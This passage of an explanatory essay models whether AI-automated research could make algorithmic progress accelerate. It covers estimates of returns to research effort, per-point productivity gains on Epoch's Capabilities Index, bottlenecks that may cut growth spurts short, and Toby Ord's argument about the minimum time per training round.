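The first quantity is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives ln 3/ln 3 = 1. For the third quantity, they use how scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index have risen with compute to estimate that algorithms 2.7 times as efficient would add about 6.5 points.

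The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point on the index. Suppose algorithms become twice as efficient, which adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2). With a return of 1, research effort then has to double just to keep algorithms improving at the same rate. Progress accelerates only if those 4.5 points make AI useful enough to more than double research effort.

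The available figures fall short of this. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If AI has since made research four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain per point is

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

Over 4.5 points, that increases research effort by about half instead of doubling it. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very probably too high, and a twofold gain would give only 4.4% per point. But these figures are averages over more than a year, and each point has probably been worth more recently than at the start.

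The result also depends heavily on the first quantity. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guessed, while research effort triples, the return to research is ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that research effort may now be growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors called its calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

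An acceleration might also end quickly. Suppose a model's training cost has two equal parts and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total cost to 55% of the original, which makes training about 1.8 times as efficient overall. Further improvements to that part can't raise overall efficiency beyond twice the original. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably help most with work that is cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, which are expensive to test.

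More compute may also be needed. If better algorithms help mainly at large scale, as Gundlach's comparison of the transformer and the LSTM suggests, automated researchers could find methods that nobody yet has enough chips to use.

AI could also become much better at optimising algorithms without improving equally at less orderly work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. But they note that a narrow search might find a method that lets models learn from much less data, or keep learning after release. Sceptics such as Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes list these among the abilities current systems lack, so a search that began with routine optimisation could supply one of the missing ideas.

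Even a strong feedback loop takes time, because developers have to train each new model before it can help with the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows that capability can't grow to infinity in a finite time unless the time for each round rapidly approaches zero. If the first round took twelve months, the second six, the third three and so on, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years. But if training and testing a model always took at least a month, there could be at most twelve rounds a year. Progress could still be faster than exponential under that limit if each round brought a larger proportional gain than the one before.
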